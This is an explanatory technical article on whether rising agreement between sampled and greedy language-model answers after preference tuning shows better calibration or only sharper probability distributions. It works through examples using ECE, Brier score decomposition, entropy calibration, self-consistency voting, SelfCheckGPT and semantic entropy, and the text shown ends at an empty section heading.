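# Does agreement between sampled and greedy outputs measure calibration or just distribution sharpening?

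## What does it mean for sampled and greedy answers to agree?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to what might come next and choosing a continuation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable continuation at every step, which gives one fixed answer. Sampling draws continuations at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the answer can vary from run to run. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. A temperature of 0 gives the greedy answer, and 0.7 and 1 are common choices for sampling. How often the sampled answers match the greedy one roughly indicates how strongly the model's probabilities favor that answer.

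Sampled and greedy answers tend to agree more after preference tuning, a late stage of training that favours outputs judged better by people or by models standing in for them. A model that used to give four different answers across ten samples may afterwards give the same answer nine times, at both temperature 0.7 and temperature 1. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) describe tuned models as generally less sensitive to sampling settings, and attribute this to probability concentrating on fewer continuations. Whether closer agreement also means better-founded confidence, with answers differing only where the model is likely to be wrong, depends on what agreement measures and how that differs from calibration.

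### From token probabilities to an answer

Given a prompt and the text written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Greedy decoding produces the greedy answer by repeatedly appending the most probable token until that token is an end marker. The greedy answer is reproducible only if the weights, prompt, numerical environment and decoding settings all stay fixed (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026), so the same question can produce a different greedy answer on different hardware.

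Sampling draws each token at random instead. At temperature T, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

q(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T)

Here p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, q(v) is the probability the sampler uses, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 the sampler uses these probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.7 they become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and at T = 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, notes that as T approaches 0, the leading token takes all the probability and sampling becomes greedy decoding. A low enough temperature will therefore make almost any model's samples agree with its greedy answer without any training,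 so an agreement figure means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

### What the stages of training do

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, so it continues a prompt and does not necessarily answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's large open model. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the right name and then continues with other office-holders and scraps of web pages.

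Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the training data. Developers train the model on questions followed by good answers until it responds to a question with an answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Lambert points out that RLHF works on whole responses, whereas instruction tuning works token by token, and that RLHF also pushes the model away from responses people liked less. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, by updating the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. "Preference tuning"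 here covers RLHF, DPO and related methods.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgements of quality with an automatic check, such as whether a maths problem's final number is right or a program passes its tests. It differs from preference tuning, though many models go through both.

Yang and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it has had instruction tuning or RLHF, so a difference between a base model and an aligned one could come from either stage. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing the model just before that stage with the model just after it.

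### Counting agreement

The agreement rate for a question is the share of sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. Requiring identical wording would be too strict. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", all of which are the same answer. Longer answers are even less likely to match word for word. If the leading token has probability 0.9 at each of twenty steps, a random draw reproduces the greedy string with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, even if nearly every draw means the same thing. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that being the most probable choice at each step confers almost no advantage over many steps.

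*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measures agreement in a typical way. For each question, Gabriel and Wang generate the greedy answer and ten samples at temperature 0.7. A smaller model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, then puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. The agreement rate is the fraction of the ten samples in the greedy answer's group. Gabriel and Wang also compute cruder versions that compare the full strings, the first three words or only the first word.

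Crude measures of agreement, such as exact string match, can mislead when comparing a model before and after tuning. Suppose a model answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, and tuning teaches it to always write "Paris". String agreement with the greedy answer rises from 0.5 to 1, even though agreement in meaning was already 1. Preference tuning changes style a lot, so some of any rise in string agreement probably comes from more uniform wording.

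The majority share is the share of samples in the largest group, whether or not the greedy answer belongs to it. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The majority share is 0.6. The agreement rate is also 0.6 if the greedy answer is Canberra, but 0.3 if it is Sydney. The agreement rate can never exceed the majority share. Nakkiran and colleagues use the majority share, estimated from samples at temperature 1, as a model's "semantic confidence". A related measure, semantic entropy, takes in the spread over all the groups. The majority share and agreement rate are both rough estimates for a single question, since with ten samples and a true share of 0.6 the standard error is about 0.15.

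### The greedy answer need not be the most probable one

The greedy answer can fall outside the largest group of sampled answers because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Suppose the first token of an answer is either X, with probability 0.55, or Y, with probability 0.45. After X, two different answers are equally likely, so each has an overall probability of 0.275. After Y, only one answer can follow, so it has the full 0.45. Greedy decoding picks X, breaks the tie by a fixed rule, and returns an answer with probability 0.275 even though another has 0.45. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy search can miss highly probable words that follow a less probable one. Finding the most probable answer outright would mean scoring every possible sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so practitioners use the greedy answer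 instead.

In this example, the agreement rate at temperature 1 is 0.275 and the majority share is 0.45. At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities of X and Y and rescales them to about 0.60 and 0.40. The agreement rate rises to 0.30 and the majority share falls to 0.40. Lowering the temperature has moved samples towards the greedy answer and away from the model's most probable answer, which is one reason not to treat agreement with the greedy answer as a simple measure of confidence.

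### Calibration and its measures

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. The agreement rate can serve as the confidence in the greedy answer, and the majority share as the confidence in the majority answer. Both can differ from the confidence the model states when asked, and a model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on another. Calibration is a property of a set of questions, not of a single answer, so a model may be calibrated on trivia but not on arithmetic.

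A small example with 100 questions illustrates the usual measures. On 50 of the questions, the agreement rate is 0.9 and 35 of the greedy answers (70 per cent) are right. On the other 50, the agreement rate is 0.5 and 30 of the greedy answers (60 per cent) are right.

A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The first group, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, lies below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident on it. The second group, with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.6, lies above the diagonal, so the model is underconfident there.

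The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence here is 0.70 and overall accuracy is 0.65, so the gap is +0.05, which indicates slight overconfidence. The gap is small because the two groups' calibration errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancelling. It averages the absolute distance between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size, which here gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The result depends on the choice of groups, and pooling all 100 questions into one group would lower it to 0.05. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while others use groups that span equal ranges of confidence.

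A model could also get a perfect ECE of 0 by giving every one of these questions a confidence of 0.65, which would not help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A constant confidence does not earn a perfect Brier score here. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A right answer at confidence 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. Over the 100 questions, the model in this example scores 0.25, no better than a flat confidence of 0.5 would. A flat 0.65 would score about 0.23, so the variation in the model's confidence makes its score worse overall. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means it is best only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong.

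AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example it is about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so even a high value is not evidence of calibration. Raising every 0.9 to 0.99, for instance, would make the overconfidence worse without changing AUROC.

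### Sharpening and diversity collapse

Sharpening means concentrating probability on outputs that were already likely. The simplest form is tempering, which raises every probability to a power above 1 and rescales, as a temperature below 1 does to each token. The same operation can also apply to complete answers. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) defines the result, the power distribution, for an exponent α greater than 1:

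π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(z | x)^α

where p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x and the sum runs over all possible answers z. If one answer was twice as probable as another, it becomes 2^α times as probable.

Sharpening token probabilities and sharpening whole-answer probabilities can have opposite effects. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to what each operation takes into account. Temperature rescales the probabilities of next tokens without regard to the answers they lead to, while the power distribution reweights whole answers and so takes probability away from an opening whose continuations are all uncertain. In the example with X and Y, squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalizing raises the answer behind Y from 0.45 to 0.57 and lowers each answer behind X from 0.275 to 0.21. Agreement with the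 original greedy answer falls even though the distribution has become sharper.

When answers are grouped by meaning, sharpening the distribution over strings can change which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives answer A in ten different wordings, each with probability 0.06, for a total of 0.6, and answer B in a single wording with probability 0.4. Squaring each wording's probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1 lowers A to about 0.18 and raises B to about 0.82.

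Much of the literature uses "sharpening" more loosely, without specifying an exponent. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) describes distribution sharpening in the debate about RLVR as the concentration of probability on reasoning paths that the base model already produces. That debate contrasts sharpening with training that gives the model solutions it could hardly have reached before.

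Diversity collapse is the loss of distinct outputs under repeated sampling after tuning. It is observed in a batch of samples, whereas sharpening is a change in the underlying probabilities. The two often occur together, but collapse can also happen because tuning moved probability onto a phrasing or format that used to be rare. Not every loss of diversity is bad. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separate the removal of incorrect outputs from narrowing among the correct ones. A model becomes less diverse if it stops giving wrong answers or if it stops using one of two valid methods, and a single diversity score does not distinguish these cases.

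### Two readings of a rise in agreement

Suppose preference tuning raises the average agreement rate on a set of questions from 0.6 to 0.8. If the increase reflects better calibration, the tuned model's agreement rates match the accuracy of its greedy answers more closely than the earlier model's did. About 80 per cent of the greedy answers should be correct among questions with an agreement rate near 0.8, and about half among those near 0.5.

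On the sharpening reading, tuning concentrates probability on answers that were already likely, whether or not they were right. Sampled and greedy answers then agree more often because the distribution is narrower, and that increase alone is no reason to trust the answers more.

Better calibration and distribution sharpening are rival explanations for a rise in agreement, but both can be true of the same model. For example, sharpening alone might raise agreement from 60 to 80 per cent without changing how many greedy answers are right. If 80 per cent were right both before and after tuning, the earlier model was underconfident, with a calibration gap (agreement minus accuracy) of −0.2, and sharpening closed the gap. If 60 per cent were right both times, the earlier model had no gap, and sharpening opened one of +0.2. The agreement rates are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart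 requires some record of which answers were right.

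## Can agreement alone show that a model is calibrated?

Agreement alone cannot show that a model is calibrated, because measuring calibration requires an answer key and agreement is computed only from the model's outputs. Changing the key could change accuracy to anything from 0 to 1, but every agreement rate would stay the same. Two models can therefore have identical agreement on every question and very different calibration. Taking more samples or grouping answers by meaning more accurately would make the agreement rate more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether the answers are correct.

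The same limit applies in *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves. In its earlier case studies, the model can compute everything the training signal requires, but calibration also requires an outside source for whether an answer is correct.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a numerical example. Answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent, but the model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. Its greedy answer is B, and its samples agree with B 80 per cent of the time, but B is right only 30 per cent of the time. If B were right 80 per cent of the time, the same outputs would be perfectly calibrated. Real models show milder versions of this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares two models on GPQA, a set of very hard science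 questions. Their majority answers were equally accurate (0.48), but the model with higher agreement was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.41.

The change in the calibration gap equals the change in agreement minus the change in accuracy, so it can't be calculated from agreement rates alone.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible single-token answers. Its greedy answer is therefore its most probable one. With enough samples at temperature 1, the agreement rate and the majority share both approach the probability it gives that answer, which is its confidence. On 50 easy questions, its confidence is 0.9 and 90 per cent of its preferred answers are right. On the 50 hard ones, the figures are 0.6 and 60 per cent. Mean agreement and accuracy are both 0.75, so the calibration gap is zero. The ECE is also zero because confidence matches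 accuracy within each group.

Now suppose tuning only squares the two probabilities for each question and rescales them, as sampling at temperature 0.5 would. On the easy questions, confidence becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. On the hard ones, it becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.692. Mean agreement rises from 0.75 to 0.84. Squaring cannot change which of two probabilities is larger, so the preferred answers and their accuracy stay the same. The model is now overconfident by about 0.09 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.09.

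A second tuned model has the same confidences as the first, 0.988 and 0.692, but its training also taught it some of the answers. It gets 98.8 per cent of the easy questions right and 69.2 per cent of the hard ones, so its ECE is zero. Someone who saw only the two tuned models' sampled and greedy answers would find the same agreement rates in both.

The Brier score does separate them. The original model averages 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on easy questions and 0.24 on hard ones, or 0.165 overall. The sharpened model scores slightly worse, at 0.173, and the model that learned scores better, at 0.113.

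| Model | Mean agreement | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Sharpened | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.173 |
| Improved | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.113 |

The table gives the accuracy of the greedy answer, which sharpening does not change. Sharpening alone does, however, raise the accuracy of a single random sample from 0.67 to 0.71. The original model's samples sometimes differ from a greedy answer that is right. After sharpening, samples match the greedy answer more often, and that answer is right more often than not. An evaluation that scores one sample per question would therefore show improvement even though the model has learned nothing about the questions.

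### Splitting the Brier score

A formula from weather forecasting shows where the differences in Brier score come from. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published it in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets it out for forecasts that take a limited number of distinct values:

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

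P_k is one of the confidence values the model uses, n_k is the number of questions with that confidence, a_k is the share of them it gets right, N is the total number of questions and ā is overall accuracy. The first sum, the calibration term, is the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy. Forecasters call it reliability, although a larger value is worse. The second sum, resolution, measures how far accuracy in each confidence group departs from overall accuracy. It lowers the score, so a larger value is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when that is 50 per cent.

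Siegert derives the calibration, resolution and uncertainty terms from the Brier scores of the original forecast and two others. The recalibrated forecast replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence, and the constant forecast always equals overall accuracy. The calibration term is the original forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score. Resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score. For the sharpened model, recalibration changes 0.988 back to 0.9 and 0.692 back to 0.6, which lowers the score from 0.173 to 0.165. A constant forecast of 0.75 scores 0.1875, so the calibration term is about 0.008 and resolution is 0.0225.

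| Model | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.023 | 0.188 |
| Sharpened | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.188 |
| Improved | 0 | 0.022 | 0.134 |

Sharpening changed only the calibration term. The sharpened model separates its easy questions from its hard ones as well as before, but its confidences are wrong. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration error as the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the confidences would remove, and refinement error as the part that would remain. In the example, that adjustment is to take square roots and rescale, which exactly undoes the squaring.

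The improved model's resolution falls slightly, and its better score comes from the uncertainty term. In weather forecasting, that term depends only on the weather, so forecasters can't change it. Here the event being forecast is "this model's answer is right", so a more accurate model changes how often the event occurs, and with it the uncertainty term. A lower Brier score after tuning may therefore reflect higher accuracy, better calibration or both, and the terms have to be reported separately to show which.

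The result for the sharpened model depends on every question having two answers. With more answers, tempering can also change which questions rank highest by confidence. Suppose one question splits evenly between two answers, while on another the leading answer has probability 0.45 and eleven rivals have 0.05 each. The first question starts with the higher confidence. After the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to 1, its confidence is still 0.5, but the second question's rises to 0.88. Whether that reordering helps or hurts discrimination depends on which answers are right.

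### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts alone. Agreement measures sharpness in this sense. If two models are both calibrated, the one with higher agreement is more useful, but high agreement is not evidence that a model is calibrated.

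The ordering matters because calibration alone is a weak requirement. In their simulation, a number μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, both pass a standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. Two other forecasters with built-in biases also pass, or come so close that the plots look the same. Sharpness distinguishes the ideal forecaster from the climatological one. A language model with the same confidence on every question resembles the climatological forecaster, because it can have a perfect ECE but has no resolution.

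Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, adds a forecaster with the opposite failing. It knows μ but gets the sign wrong, so it centres each forecast on −μ. Its forecasts are exactly as sharp as the ideal forecaster's, and because μ is as often positive as negative, a long record of them would have the same overall distribution. Only comparing the forecasts with the outcomes distinguishes the two forecasters. The ideal forecaster's mean forecasts have no systematic error, while the sign-reversed ones have an average squared bias of 4.

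Pohle also points out a limit of the sharpness principle. Its proof requires forecasts that are perfectly calibrated given the information in the forecasts themselves, and real forecasts seldom are. For imperfect ones, Pohle replaces sharpness with resolution and asks for high resolution and low miscalibration together, since improving one may cost something in the other. For language models this is the more useful version. In the 100-question example, squaring the probabilities raised sharpness and left resolution where it was, so by Pohle's standard the sharpened model had gained nothing to set against its new overconfidence. (Some of the literature, including Berta and colleagues, uses the word "sharpness" for what is here called resolution.)

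### When sharpening is a correction

The example started from a calibrated model, so sharpening could only make calibration worse. Suppose instead that the model starts underconfident. It still gets 90 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones right, but its confidences are only 0.75 and 0.55. Mean agreement is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.75, so the calibration gap is −0.10. The ECE is 0.10 and the Brier score is 0.177.

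Squaring and rescaling the probabilities turns 0.75 into 0.9 and 0.55 into 0.6. Agreement rises to 0.75, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score improves to 0.165. Squaring once more produces the sharpened model from before, with agreement of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.09. Both steps applied the same operation to the same questions, left the answers unchanged and raised agreement by about the same amount. The only difference was that the model was underconfident before the first step and calibrated before the second.

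### Entropy calibration

The same question arises for whole passages of text, which may have no single right answer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares two averages of the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a text, which is large when that probability is low. The average over text the model generates is the model's entropy, a measure of how widely its probability is spread. The average over text written by people is the model's log loss. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal.

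Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) derive entropy calibration from ordinary calibration in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. Top-answer calibration requires the model's preferred answer to be right as often as it would be if the truth were drawn from the model's own probabilities. They replace "right or wrong" with log loss, which suits open-ended text better. The model's loss on real text must then match its entropy, which is the loss it would expect if its own distribution were the true one. Finally, they require this match only on average, not separately at each level of uncertainty. Entropy calibration is therefore a weaker requirement than the calibration of answers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

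The 100 questions can illustrate this if we treat the correct answers as the human text. With natural logarithms, the original model has an entropy of 0.50 and a log loss of 0.50. The sharpened model's entropy drops to 0.34 while its log loss rises to 0.57, so it is less uncertain than its errors warrant. The underconfident model has an entropy of 0.63 and a log loss of 0.54, and squaring its probabilities lowers both to 0.50.

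Language models trained only on text tend to resemble the underconfident case when they write at length. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was about as uncertain at each word of real text as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely options. On its own long generations, the figure was 61.2. This is probably because small errors accumulate. During training the model always continues human text, but in use it continues its own, and one odd word makes the next harder to predict.

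Some sharpening is then a correction, and Braverman and colleagues prove that a suitable amount exists. They choose the exponent α of the power distribution over whole texts to minimize log loss on human text. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to α is zero. This derivative is the average surprisal of human text minus that of text from the sharpened distribution, both measured with the original model's probabilities. The two averages are therefore equal, which makes the sharpened model's entropy equal to its log loss. This log loss cannot exceed the original model's, because the options include α = 1, which leaves the model unchanged. But choosing α requires human text. Entropy, like agreement, depends only on the model, so it cannot show how much sharpening is enough.

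This procedure is impractical because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Practitioners instead lower the temperature token by token, which is not equivalent. Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. Entropy was well above log loss, and the difference grew as the text got longer. On ordinary prose, larger models were hardly better than small ones. Lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced entropy, which brought the models closer to entropy calibration, but it also raised log loss, meaning they assigned less probability to human-written text. Instruction-tuned versions generally showed the same tradeoff, and the largest ended up with too little entropy. The exception was the Llama 3 models, whose calibration seemed to get worse with tuning, though Cao and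 colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer configuration.

These results make it plausible that part of the concentration seen after tuning corrects a real defect in base models, but they do not carry over directly to question answering. Matching human text is a different goal from being right, and a model could have the right entropy over a paragraph while being overconfident about the one date in it. The excess entropy also builds up over hundreds of tokens, whereas a short factual answer has few tokens over which errors can accumulate.

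### Premises that would make rising agreement informative

Rising agreement can still be evidence of better calibration if we also know, for example, that the earlier model was underconfident on the same questions. Base models that reason step by step before answering may be underconfident. The rise must also be small enough, because sharpening can overshoot. If agreement was on average 0.10 below accuracy and accuracy doesn't change, the average gap shrinks only if agreement rises by less than 0.20. With a larger rise, the model becomes more overconfident than it was underconfident. Knowing the earlier gap requires labelled answers for the earlier model, and anyone who has them could usually check the tuned model the same way.

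If we make the stronger assumption that the tuned model is itself calibrated, we can estimate its accuracy from agreement. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves a theorem of this kind for ensembles, which are groups of networks trained with different random choices. If the classes to which an ensemble gives probability q are correct a fraction q of the time, for every q, then the average rate at which two members disagree equals the members' average error rate. Kirsch and Gal show that the result holds for any single model that outputs probabilities, so it also covers two independent samples from a language model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. They call the expected agreement between such samples the "predicted accuracy", which is the accuracy the model would have if the correct answers were distributed according to its own probabilities.

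In the 100-question example, two samples from the original model agree 67 per cent of the time, and a single sample is right 67 per cent of the time, as the theorem requires. After sharpening, two samples agree 77 per cent of the time, but a single sample is right only 71 per cent of the time. Anyone who still relied on the theorem would overestimate the model's accuracy and could not detect the error from the samples alone. Kirsch and Gal object that the approach is circular, because it is meant to estimate accuracy without labels but works only for calibrated models, and checking calibration requires labels. The problem is worse for preference tuning, where the question is whether the model is calibrated.

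A link between agreement and accuracy measured once on labelled questions may not hold elsewhere. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives some support for assuming that it does. It uses agreement among samples in place of missing labels and finds that agreement tracks correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, though it states that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct. But a link that holds across questions for a fixed model may not hold once the model changes. In the example, an agreement rate of 0.9 meant 90 per cent accuracy before sharpening. After sharpening, the agreement rate on the same questions is 0.988, but accuracy is still 90 per cent. The link can also shift without tuning. Kirsch and Gal tested ensembles of image classifiers and found that calibration got worse on the inputs where the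 members disagreed most, which are the inputs where an estimate of accuracy matters most.

What a rise in agreement shows also depends on what the training rewarded. If the reward depended on correct answers, accuracy may have risen too. If the reward was agreement itself, the rise is guaranteed and is not evidence of better accuracy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied methods that reward a model for matching the majority of its own samples, or for being confident, without any check on the answers. Their analysis shows that these methods all converge towards a sharpened version of the initial model. Sharpening helps when the model's initial confidence lines up with correctness, and fails badly when it does not. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell under every method, and when it collapsed depended mainly on the initial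 model.

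## How well does agreement among samples predict correctness?

When most of a model's samples give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than one with less support. On hard questions the relationship is usually weak, and accuracy can be 94 per cent on one set of questions and 52 per cent on another despite similarly high agreement.

Methods that treat agreement as evidence of correctness assume that correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, since different valid ways of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) argued similarly in *SelfCheckGPT* that a model's samples should repeat a fact it has learned, while made-up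 details should change from sample to sample.

How well agreement predicts correctness depends on how widely the wrong answers are spread. Suppose each sample has a 40 per cent chance of being right. If the other 60 per cent is spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, forty samples will contain about sixteen copies of the right answer and two of each wrong one, so the most common answer will almost certainly be right. If the whole 60 per cent falls on a single wrong answer, the right answer will be the most common only about one time in ten. Each sample is equally accurate in both cases, but the most common answer's share is about 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second, so agreement is higher where the most common answer is usually wrong.

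### Self-consistency voting

The main methods date from 2022 to 2024 and are still in use, but their original results come from models that are several generations old.

Self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues, starts with a prompt containing a few worked solutions. The model then samples many solutions to a new problem, 40 in the main experiments, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and returns the most common answer.

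One problem in the self-consistency paper is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy answer from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, was 40 miles, because its solution didn't subtract the last 15. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. If ten samples gave 25 six times, 40 three times and 20 once, self-consistency would return 25 with a majority share of 0.6, but the rate of agreement with the greedy answer would be only 0.3.

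On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding to 74.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples that gave the majority answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-adjusted probability under the model gave almost the same accuracy (74.1 per cent). The model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions, so the useful information was the number of solutions that reached each answer.

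Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution of answers, which can make voting less accurate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, found that as temperature rose, single samples became less accurate but a vote over enough samples became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, votes over 40 samples on the MATH benchmark averaged 36.5 per cent accuracy across temperatures from 0.1 to 1, and 40.8 per cent at the best temperature. At lower temperatures, it takes fewer samples to find the most common answer, but that answer is less often right. With only a few samples, a lower temperature can still be better because a vote among widely spread answers is noisy.

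If a model favours a wrong answer, voting is less accurate than taking a single sample, as in the calculation above. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happens to small models on most hard science problems.

### Checking one answer against the samples

SelfCheckGPT checks a particular text against samples, so its score is closer to the agreement rate than to the majority share. Manakul and colleagues generated a main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1 from the same prompt. In the most accurate version, they prompted a language model to check whether each sampled passage supports a given sentence of the main one. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. In the bike example, seven of the ten samples don't support the greedy answer of 40, so it scores 0.7, which is 1 minus the agreement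 rate.

Manakul and colleagues tested their method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Annotators judged 73 per cent of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. The researchers measured how well the method detected these sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score 73. The method scored 93.4, compared with at most 87.5 for measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

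They also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article. The score for detecting inaccurate sentences in general barely changed (93.6). On the harder task of finding badly inaccurate sentences in passages that were not entirely made up, the score rose from 53 to 65. Some errors that the samples missed were therefore detectable with an outside source.

### Semantic entropy

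Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in three steps. They sample several answers, group them by meaning, and add up the probability of each group. The entropy is then

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum runs over the groups. It is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread out.

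Their example asks for the capital of France. A model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two because they mean the same thing gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. The ten bike answers, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have a semantic entropy of 0.90.

The bike calculation uses the share of samples in each group in place of the model's probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that this works about as well as using the probabilities, so the method is usable when a developer does not reveal them. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping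 by meaning. The models included Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had preference-tuned, so tuning had not removed the signal.

Turning a semantic entropy such as 0.90 into a probability of being right still requires labelled answers. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case, the samples gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" or "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

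Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Such errors are still included in their AUROC and lower it.

### Three scores from one set of samples

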